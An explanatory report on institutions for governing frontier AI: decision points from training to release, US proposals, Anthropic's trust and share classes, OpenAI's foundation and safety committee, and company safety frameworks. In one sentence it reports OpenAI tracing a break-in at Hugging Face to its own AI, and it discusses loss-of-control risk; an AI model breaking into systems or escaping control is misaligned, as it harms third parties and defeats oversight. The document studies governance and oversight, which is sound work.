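# Institutions for governing frontier AI development: proposed designs and the existing bodies that come closest

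## The decisions to be governed and how to judge who makes them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer for a user, and its developers often discover other abilities only after building it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train such models. Frontier AI governance concerns who decides whether a company may train, use or release a new model, what evidence the decision is based on, and who can overrule it.

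Any rule for frontier AI has to specify which models it covers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager), a summary of a 2023 white paper, defines frontier models as highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by designing chemical weapons or evading human control. This definition reflects the reason for regulating, but nobody can apply it with confidence before testing the model. Laws therefore usually rely on the amount of computing power used in training, which a company knows in advance but which tracks danger only roughly. The US government has struggled with the same problem in its review of new models. In July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the meaning of "frontier model" among the open questions. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s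 New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework and that its coverage remained unclear.

### From training run to monitoring

A new model starts as a plan for a training run. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. In later phases, which include reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for completing tasks and behaving as intended. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues expected the computing alone to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is why few companies face the first decision, whether to start a run.

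*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of the announcement, adds that small-scale research continues and that Anthropic will postpone the run again if it finds its safeguards inadequate in January, a condition the company set and will judge for itself.

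The developer's own staff usually get a new model first, and they use it to write code and, increasingly, to help build the next model. This internal use calls for a separate decision because a model with access to a company's systems can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI, for example, traced the July 2026 break-in at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face to its own AI. Anthropic is trying out a pause at this point too. For 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News reports that the company may still use the model for security and safety research during that time if it has found the model safe for internal use. The pause is meant to give human researchers time to study the model before it helps build a successor.

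The third decision, release, has more than two possible outcomes. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted release to withholding the model until its risks have fallen. Much of the range between consists of release with safeguards, such as limits on how the model responds to risky instructions. A developer may also give access only to selected customers, or publish the weights, which it cannot undo. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped the rollout of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

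Decisions continue after release, because users discover abilities that the tests missed and outside programmers attach tools that make a model more powerful. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat the risk assessment whenever such information emerges and adjust the safeguards accordingly. The developer can restrict the model or switch it off as long as it runs on the developer's servers.

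### Who decides today

In the United States the company decides at each of these points, with occasional exceptions such as the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models. *United States*, a November 2026 survey by the lawyer Tam, describes the federal measures as largely voluntary and says the stricter bills in Congress had not yet become law. California requires large developers to report critical incidents and to publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Conner calls the federal review a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that a company may find the review hard to refuse even though it is voluntary.

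The White House has also obtained promises from AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies agreed on 3 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for company restraint on the grounds that it spreads. When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he says, rivals soon take an interest in that practice. Anthropic's example has force because the company leads the field, but he concedes that leading also accelerates the field. Restraint costs money as well. Amodei writes of "costly delays" in launching models, a phrase quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve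 safety*, which also reports that Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days before. Now that the company has public shareholders, more people will ask what each delay costs them. Still, Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### What a governing system has to do

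Anderljung and colleagues name three building blocks of regulation: standards, visibility for the regulator, and compliance. Those are broad headings, and each covers jobs that call for different skills and powers. Split up, they come to eight tasks:

- writing standards that say what a developer must test and what protection a given capability requires;
- seeing inside the company, through documents, staff and the models themselves;
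- testing models for dangerous abilities and for failures of control;
- permitting or refusing a training run, an internal use or a release;
- checking continuously that the company still does what it promised;
- investigating accidents and near misses;
- punishing violations;
- coordinating across borders, so that a developer cannot escape a rule by moving and governments do not each hold back for fear of the others.

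A single body need not do all of this work, and there are reasons to divide it. For example, an agency that approved a model has a motive to play down its own role when it investigates an accident involving that model.

### What "ideal" depends on

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has asked what system of governance one would set up for a company, a country or any other body if one could start from scratch. He calls this subject "ideal governance", and it covers what a constitution would: who holds authority, how they get it, what rules bind them and how those rules can be changed. He asked partly because of AI companies. Shareholder control seemed to him a poor fit for a firm whose decisions could affect everyone, but giving the whole world a vote seemed no better for a small firm whose work few people understand. He had spoken with leaders of several organisations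 facing this problem and found no body of research to send them to.

Two of his observations apply well beyond companies. Any reform has to be made under the existing rules, so early choices are hard to undo. Habits, personalities and informal influence can also make a body work quite differently from how its charter describes, which is a reason to look at its record as well as its formal powers.

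People also disagree about the ideal because they fear different things. Someone who mainly expects accidents will want good reporting and frequent inspection, and can accept some failures as part of learning. Someone worried about misuse, such as a terrorist getting help with a weapon, will care most about the release decision and the security of the weights. Someone worried about loss of control, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot correct it, will care most about earlier decisions on training and internal use. Some people with this worry think such systems should not be built at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

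A strong licensing agency appeals to people with any of those worries but alarms those who fear concentrated power, because it could shut out small competitors and give a government leverage over the rest. People concerned about lost benefits, such as delayed medicines, want quick decisions and narrow powers. Anthropic tries to satisfy several of these groups in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It wants government to be able to stop or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe, but it also warns against overly broad regulatory power.

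The underlying disagreement is about whether developers can make the risks very small by working carefully. Amodei believes they can if they make the right choices. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, an institution's main job is to verify that developers take care; otherwise, verification is not enough and somebody needs the authority to forbid the work.

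### Five questions

The same five questions can be put to any body that claims a part in these decisions, whichever risk one fears most:

1. What can it see?
2. What can it decide?
3. Who appoints and pays it?
4. What follows if a company disobeys it?
5. Do its staff and its speed match the task?

A body that sees only what a company chooses to write down is easy to mislead. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another for real use. He also doubts that testing is enough. The major developers already test their models before release and let outsiders test them, but a test has no effect unless someone is required to act on the result.

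In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature can easily spend four years on one statute. In the same length of time, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

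The question about appointment and pay is there because of capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve those it oversees instead of the public. This seldom requires bribery. An auditor may depend on the audited company for next year's contract, and an official may hope for a job in the industry or hear only the industry's view of every problem. Anderljung and colleagues leave open how much capture should worry designers of AI regulation, and mention two possible remedies, more expertise inside the regulator and a waiting period before staff move between industry and government. These can conflict. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, so a strict waiting period protects a regulator's independence but makes its posts harder to fill. The white paper illustrates the difficulty, since employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and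 Microsoft helped write it, and the summary calls readers' suspicion on this account healthy.

A restaurant kitchen illustrates the questions. A public food inspector and a hygiene consultant hired by the owner might look at the same refrigerator and give very different answers, though details vary from place to place.

| Question | Public inspector | Owner's consultant |
|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | Kitchen, stores and records, often without notice | Whatever the owner shows |
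| What can it decide? | To order repairs or close the kitchen | Only what to recommend |
| Who appoints and pays it? | Local government | The owner |
| What follows if the restaurant disobeys? | Fines, closure, loss of the licence | Nothing, or the end of the contract |
| Do staff and speed match? | Mostly: kitchens change slowly and the rules are well established | As far as the owner's budget goes |

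An existing body approximates a proposed design on a given task when its answers match those the design calls for, and any answers that don't match are the gap. Suppose a design calls for a public agency that can enter an AI developer's offices unannounced and stop the use of a dangerous model. For continuous checking, a food inspector matches this design on the first four questions but not the fifth, because one or two visits a year would miss entire generations of models and AI has no test as dependable as checking meat with a thermometer. For permission before release, the gap is in the second answer, because the AI agency would have to rule on each new model. A food inspector can keep a restaurant from opening, but nobody approves each new dish.

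### What five American proposals take for granted

Designs have gaps of their own, in the form of conditions that their authors assume and do not supply. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for such conditions in five proposals from 2023 and 2024:

- OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk;
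- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by three civil society groups including the AI Now Institute;
- the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues;
- California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024;
- a framework by four US senators against extreme risks.

For each proposal, the CSET researchers asked why to govern, what to govern, who should do it and how. They then compared the answers with one another, checking for example whether the people with a given duty could use the tool the proposal gives them. They recorded as an assumption every condition that had to hold for the proposal to work, and counted an assumption as shared if at least two proposals contained it. They left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely put their measures in any order.

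The five proposals overlap most on information and procedure. All of them rely on disclosure by companies, on safety standards or risk-management frameworks, and on information sharing between developers, users and government. Four give government the main responsibility for oversight; the exception is OpenAI's, which deals with its internal policies. Four need a government with enough technical talent for work such as setting standards, and four need independent auditors with the capacity and access to examine AI systems.

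The proposals differ in their techniques. Preventing the theft of models, watermarking AI output, tracing harm to its source and monitoring large purchases of computing power each appear in only two or three of them. The white paper and the senators' framework include licences, while SB 1047 does not. Only SB 1047 depends on developers being able to shut a model down completely. The senators named no penalty for breaking their rules, so their framework leaves the fourth of the five questions unanswered.

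The proposals also differ on timing. Under OpenAI's 2023 proposal, the governance structure would rule on deployment but not on earlier training decisions. The white paper and the civil society proposal cover development as well. Amodei, who runs a rival company, now wants mandatory risk assessments before training and before internal use, which a rule covering only release would miss.

CSET's counts need careful interpretation because a proposal that omits an assumption does not necessarily reject it, and the five documents, which the researchers picked for their concreteness and variety, do not represent all of American opinion. Some classifications were also difficult. SB 1047, for example, splits duties between developers and the state, so the researchers had to decide which had more. An assumption that several proposals share can also be false. Narayanan and colleagues cite research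 that found auditors who lacked independence and audit standards with poorly defined scope, and they point to a shortage of technical talent in the United States. A shortage of capable auditors would weaken four of the five proposals, and so would a shortage of technical staff in government.

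## Who controls the company: boards, trusts and foundations

The shortage of auditors and technical officials would matter less if someone inside each company had the authority and the motive to stop a dangerous project. Corporate law gives the board of directors the final say on most questions, and some AI companies have changed the usual rules about who chooses the board.

### How legal control works

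OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. In such a company, the shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they must approve the largest transactions, such as a merger. Executives decide nearly everything else, including whether to train or release a model, unless the board has reserved that decision for itself.

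Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. Directors owe the same duties whoever put them on the board, so a trust that elects a director cannot tell her how to vote. The charter, the company's founding document, sets out the classes of shares and the votes each class carries. The board normally has to propose any amendment to the charter, and a majority of shareholder votes has to approve it. An amendment that harms one class's rights normally needs that class's consent as well.

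Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

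The difference is clearest when somebody offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk unfit to run the site, their duties would have kept them from refusing such a high price. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

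Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation decide for themselves how to balance profit against the public benefit, so they can also favor profit. Judges rarely second-guess informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground. Delaware requires the company to report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years but does not require an outside audit of the report. A majority shareholder vote can end the company's status as a benefit corporation. Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up the status a year later.

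Public benefit status therefore protects directors who want to be careful, and does little to those who don't. The choice of directors matters more.

### A trust with three seats out of five

In 2023, Anthropic planned for a trust to elect one of its five directors at first, then two, and finally three, leaving shareholders to elect the other two. If the trust's three directors voted together, they could replace the chief executive and refuse a merger, a new issue of shares or a charter amendment. They could also require the board's consent for every model release, but they would need to do so in advance, because management does not otherwise have to ask them about a release.

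The trustees can do none of this themselves. A spokesperson for Anthropic told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that even with three of five board seats, the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. Trustees who think a model is dangerous have to persuade their three directors, or remove the ones who disagree and find replacements. If one of the three sides with management, the vote to stop the model fails 2–3, and the company might release the model before a replacement arrives.

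Shareholders may also be able to bypass the trust. Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of them change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. If the threshold were 75%, for example, holders of just over 25% of the votes could block such a change. An investor who expected higher profits without the trust could try to buy enough shares to reach the threshold.

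Investors and staff can also get their way without a vote. An AI company needs huge amounts of money and computing power, so a major investor or cloud supplier can threaten to withhold the next instalment. Employees can threaten to leave and take their knowledge of how to build the models with them.

OpenAI's directors faced pressure from both investors and employees in November 2023. A nonprofit then controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. Four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes the campaign to reinstate him by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered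 them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Nobody had legally overruled the directors. A law firm's review, completed in March 2024, found that they had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had published almost no evidence for their decision, so employees had little reason to take their side. A board that could show a clear safety finding might have kept more of the staff, but they would still have had money at stake and another company ready to hire them.

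Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening.

### Anthropic's trust after the stock listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees. Anthropic chose the first five, and it wanted people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise who have no financial interest in the company. Under the 2023 rules, the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither management nor shareholders vote on who joins them. The trust's power comes from a special share that pays no dividends and the trustees cannot sell.

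Before listing on the stock market in November 2026, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, describe them as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
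| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes "Class T" directors, generally nothing else | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's seven founders hold the Class F share through an entity called Founder LLC. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven decides. The founders' 50.1% of voting rights does not shrink when Anthropic issues new shares. The company warned investors that the arrangement could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic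 founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites a CNBC report. An outside investor can therefore no longer simply buy enough votes to abolish the trust. Two of the largest backers, Google and Amazon, hold stock that generally carries no vote.

Anthropic tells investors that the trust elects a majority of the board, but that majority depends on a seat the trust does not control alone. According to Ortutay's account of the filing, the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have the deciding vote, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have to break ties, but it cannot appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

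Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust's Class T share lets the trust elect most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating committee, which can check the trust.

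Founders and employees acting together can also overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the filing. Employees get their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledged to charity. This probably favours people who believe in the company's mission, but in November 2023 OpenAI's employees did the most to defeat a board acting in the name of a mission.

The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or opposing management, so outsiders don't know how it would act in a dispute. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. thezvi thinks the trust resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body,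 and its membership supports this view. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher among the first trustees, left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. A more recent trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is a former judge whom Anthropic welcomed for his knowledge of law, governance and international affairs.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reports one former employee's view that the trust has no meaningful power. He also writes that the trust can delay or stop a model's release, but Ortutay and NDTV Profit describe the filing as giving it power over board seats. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagree with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors.

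The trust does best on two of the five questions, appointment and pay, because its members choose their successors and hold no stake in the company. They also advise the board and management, and the 2023 design promised them notice of actions that could significantly alter the business. They cannot make decisions about a model. If management ignores their advice, they can replace three of the seven directors, but that would take too long to stop an imminent release.

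Investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Amodei promised that day that the company would take as long as necessary over training and deployment to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The founders' votes protect him from shareholders who object to the cost of keeping this promise, but they would also protect him from shareholders who objected if he broke it.

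The founders' control will eventually end. The Standard reports that once most of them have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile shareholder could then replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. The trust would have the most influence on the board, though the decisions that worry people most may already have been made by then.

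### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26% of the Group's stock, slightly less than Microsoft held. It alone can appoint the Group's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Because it controls every seat on the board, it has more formal power than Anthropic's trust.

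When the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company it oversees. Most of the people overseeing the company's decisions had therefore taken part in making them. The Foundation also gets richer as OpenAI's stock rises, and it plans to spend the money on charitable work, which gives even a conscientious director a reason to welcome the company's growth.

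The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge the change, because they supervise charities in their states. They let it go ahead on conditions:

- On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
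- The committee's chair may not be a director of the Group but can attend its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must have no seat on the Group's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition goes further than public benefit law, which would let directors trade safety against profit. The second provides the power to halt a particular release, which Anthropic's trust lacks, but OpenAI's own staff could still use the model after a halt. The chair, Zico Kolter, is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and he and the other members depend on OpenAI's employees for most of what they know about a model.

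There is no public record of the committee halting a release against management's wishes. The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that the committee could do so, since management may have wanted to stop the rollout anyway.

The attorneys general could step in if the committee failed to act, so OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than a promise the company could withdraw. But they are elected officials with many other cases, and their staff do not specialise in AI. Private enforcement looks less promising. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued, alleging that the company had betrayed its original nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a federal court dismissed the case after a jury trial lasting weeks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

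### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other leading developers have nothing comparable. Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without success. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's super-voting shares give him a majority of the votes by himself. Such shares are common in technology companies, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares them with Anthropic's. xAI merged in February 2026 with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose stock listing concentrated power in Musk, as The Straits Times notes.

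Anthropic's seven founders have a similar share of the votes, but a majority of them must agree on how to use it. One founder who changes his mind or loses his judgement therefore cannot redirect the company alone. But the seven have worked together for years and share most of their views about AI, so they may be slow to notice a mistake they all make. The independent board committee that companies promised in the White House accord would not change any of these votes.

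### The record of foundation ownership

Companies controlled by foundations are common in Denmark, where they include the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found that foundation-owned firms replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other firms. This suggests that an owner with no shareholders of its own can be patient for decades. The differences may also arise because founders chose to give foundations healthy companies rather than failing ones.

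Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can act quickly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three-quarters of the company's votes with just over a quarter of its shares. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs, the foundation and the board disagreed about how extensively to change the board's membership. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman became chairman of the company in November. No revolt by investors or employees reversed the changes.

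The foundation stepped in because the business was doing badly, so its interests partly matched those of investors. An AI foundation would have to act when business was going well and the danger was still uncertain. The Danish record offers little evidence on whether a foundation would do that, because these foundations exist largely to keep their companies prosperous.

A public official can also restrain the owner. In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled the American chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order blocking the sale, and the trust gave up. He had strong local support because the town of Hershey depended on the company. An attorney general who tried to delay an AI model used by hundreds of millions of people might instead face public opposition.

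### Protecting safety reviewers from dismissal

Trustees and directors meet only occasionally. The employees most likely to discover a dangerous ability in a model work for the chief executive, who can dismiss or reassign them. One proposal would protect a company's internal safety body from dismissal in the way Congress protected the members of some federal agencies. For instance, a president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1935 but has since cut back such protections.

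In a company, the charter rather than a statute would set up a safety office, with fixed terms for its members, a budget that management could not cut in the middle of a term, and pay in cash instead of stock. Management could remove a member only for a listed reason, and an outside party such as a trust would have to agree that the reason was real. The charter would also have to give the office the power to delay a training run or a release, because without it, its members could only complain. Any change to these clauses would need the outside party's consent, to stop founders or investors from abolishing the office after its first unpopular decision.

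A protected budget for safety research matters at least as much as job security. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", TIME reports. His team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research, a problem that job security would not have solved.

The best objection to the proposal is that a company's safety office would be less accountable than an independent agency. A legislature can change the agency's governing law or cut its budget, and courts can overturn its decisions, but the safety office would have no such outside checks. The rules that protect good reviewers would also protect members who were wrong or had come to share management's outlook. Shorter terms, published reasons and appeals to an outside body would reduce this danger, but the more that body can correct the office,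 the more the real authority lies with that body. The proposal is therefore easier to defend as a way to keep warnings from being suppressed than as a way to give a few employees the final decision on a model.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has already set up a body with similar protections for a different purpose. Its Oversight Board, which started taking cases in 2020, reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and added more later. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions in cases. Meta has promised to carry out each ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's broader policy recommendations within 60 days but can reject them.

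The board has ruled against Meta in public many times. Its best-known case concerned the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board agreed with the suspension but objected that Facebook had set no time limit, and told the company to decide on a proper penalty within six months. Facebook then set the suspension at two years, which is a respectable result for a board that Meta created and paid for.

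The board has been less successful at getting information from the company. Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions in the Trump case. Later in 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed how widely Facebook exempted prominent users from its rules, and the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about the exemptions. Meta also keeps the largest decisions for itself. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the company afterwards for acting hastily but had no power to do more.

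A similar board for AI could copy the Oversight Board's secure funding, protection from removal and binding rulings. It would also need two powers that Meta never granted, the right to demand information and the right to decide before the company acts. Deciding beforehand matters more for AI because a company can restore a wrongly deleted post but cannot recall published model weights. The Oversight Board takes up to 90 days to decide ordinary cases and between 48 hours and 30 days to decide urgent ones, so only its urgent procedure is nearly fast enough for model releases. Most of its members are experts in law, human rights or journalism, but an AI board would need people who can read test results and tell when a company has left something out.

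## How companies review their own models

A developer's safety framework sets out how its own employees assess a model and who acts on their findings. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives normally make the final decision.

### A release under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. Safeguards are also required during development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, meaning it could open up new routes to severe harm.

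Under the framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after early tests, OpenAI could not rule this out for a forthcoming model called Astra. The company had not yet classified Astra, but it paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter security rules. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's hacking ability before release.

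At OpenAI, evidence about a model's risks goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from different departments. The group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. The chief executive or his delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Employees can report suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, but nobody outside the company has a right of appeal. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The company publishes test results and safeguards for its major models but usually not the group's advice, so outsiders cannot tell how often executives reject it.

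In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These reviews cover internal use more clearly than the older framework did. However, OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear how many the group sees.

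### A release under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, relies mainly on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis of that model. For a model it only uses internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company could therefore use such a model for a month before the public reads about those risks.

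Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report by collecting the test results, describing the safeguards and estimating the remaining danger, and they must explain whether the benefits justify it. Other employees then look for weaknesses in the draft, and outside experts usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision.

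Anthropic's board and trust have to approve the report themselves if the company's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger because competitors' models exist anyway. This is a sensible exception, since every company in a race can make that argument. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the case depends on it heavily enough to require their approval.

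Anthropic employees cannot formally appeal a decision they think is wrong, but they can report breaches of the policy anonymously. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, so many people could criticize a misleading public version. The trust can request an outside review and approves the choice of reviewers. Without such a request, Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether the resulting decisions were right.

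Anthropic also defines the threshold that makes an outside review compulsory. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In July the company clarified that a large boost from AI would not count if other factors cancelled it out and overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Its reason was that progress would then probably continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. A company that expected to cross an inconvenient threshold could issue a similar clarification for worse reasons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

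Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, assigns decisions to corporate committees rather than to the chief executive. The company's testers set "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level so that the company has time to prepare. Once a model reaches that level, a committee must accept the safety case before release.

### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has proposed that AI developers organise their reviews as banks do, in "three lines of defence". The first line is the teams that do the work, who manage the risks they create. The second is a separate risk function that sets limits and challenges those teams. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

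At OpenAI, researchers training a model would belong to the first line and the Safety Advisory Group to the second. An internal auditor might compare the group's file with the full set of test results, or check whether engineers had installed a safeguard that the company promised, but would not repeat the first two lines' tests. The auditor would report to the board, because an executive who had approved a release could otherwise tone down the findings.

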